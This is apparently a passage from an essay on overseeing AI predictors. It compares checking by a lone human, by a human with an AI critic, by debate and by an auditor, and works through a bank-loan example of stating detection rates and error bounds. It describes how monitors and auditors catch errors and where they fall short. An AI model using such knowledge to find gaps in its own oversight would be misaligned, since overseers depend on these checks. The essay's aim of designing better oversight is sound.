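| Human alone | Skilled time, such as 50 minutes for one code review | Errors that this person would notice are rare among items like those checked |
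| Human with a critic | Cheap to run, but people have to judge its false alarms | The same, extended to errors that the critic points out and the person can confirm |
| Debate | Two able models, and a judge who can check the final step | An equally able opponent couldn't show the judge a flaw in this answer |
| Auditor | A long search, such as three days for a team or up to 26% of KataGo's training compute | An attacker with a similar budget and similar methods would probably fail too |

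The methods for checking the million plans could require very different amounts of human work. If each plan took 50 minutes to review, checking 259,000 of them would take one person more than a century of full-time work. A critic could read all million, but if it wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones, people would have to judge about 50,000 false alarms. An auditor told to look for disastrous plans with high ratings could start with the highest-rated plans and might need only one.

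The four standards also suit different decisions. A person working alone is usually enough for choices that are easy to reverse, and a critic makes sense when there are too many such choices for people to review. Debate is more useful for a single important answer, provided the overseer has measured how often an opponent exposes false answers. For an irreversible plan, or one that somebody might attack, the overseer should use an auditor and have it examine the plans the system would actually choose.

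### What a claim of efficiency should state

Arbital defines efficiency relative to a domain and an observer, so a claim of efficiency has to specify both, including the observer's computing power, tools, access and time. Before deferring to a predictor because of such a claim, people should also know how the cases arise, whether one case means a single decision or a long series, and what the observer's detection rate was and how it was measured.

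For example, a bank might make the following claim about a system that predicts whether its loan officers would approve a personal loan:

- **Domain:** single applications for less than $20,000, picked at random from those the bank received in May, with the officers' considered verdict as the target.
- **Observer:** two loan officers with an AI critic of a stated version, an ordinary office computer, the applicant's full file and one hour per application. They could put their own questions to the predictor but couldn't inspect its code.
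- **Detection rate:** the officers noticed 40 of 50 errors that a colleague had secretly planted in similar files.
- **Result:** they found no errors in 500 applications. In a separate test, they tried to forecast the direction of the predictor's errors on 200 new cases, and correcting for their forecasts made its estimates no more accurate.

The officers caught 80% of the 50 planted errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89% for their detection rate. Using the lower figure, the rule of three puts the predictor's error rate below about 0.9%, if the officers notice real errors as often as planted ones. The manager could reasonably let the predictor decide ordinary small loans, where a mistake costs at most $20,000. They would need a new test before using it for mortgages, and an auditor to look for weaknesses applicants might learn to exploit.
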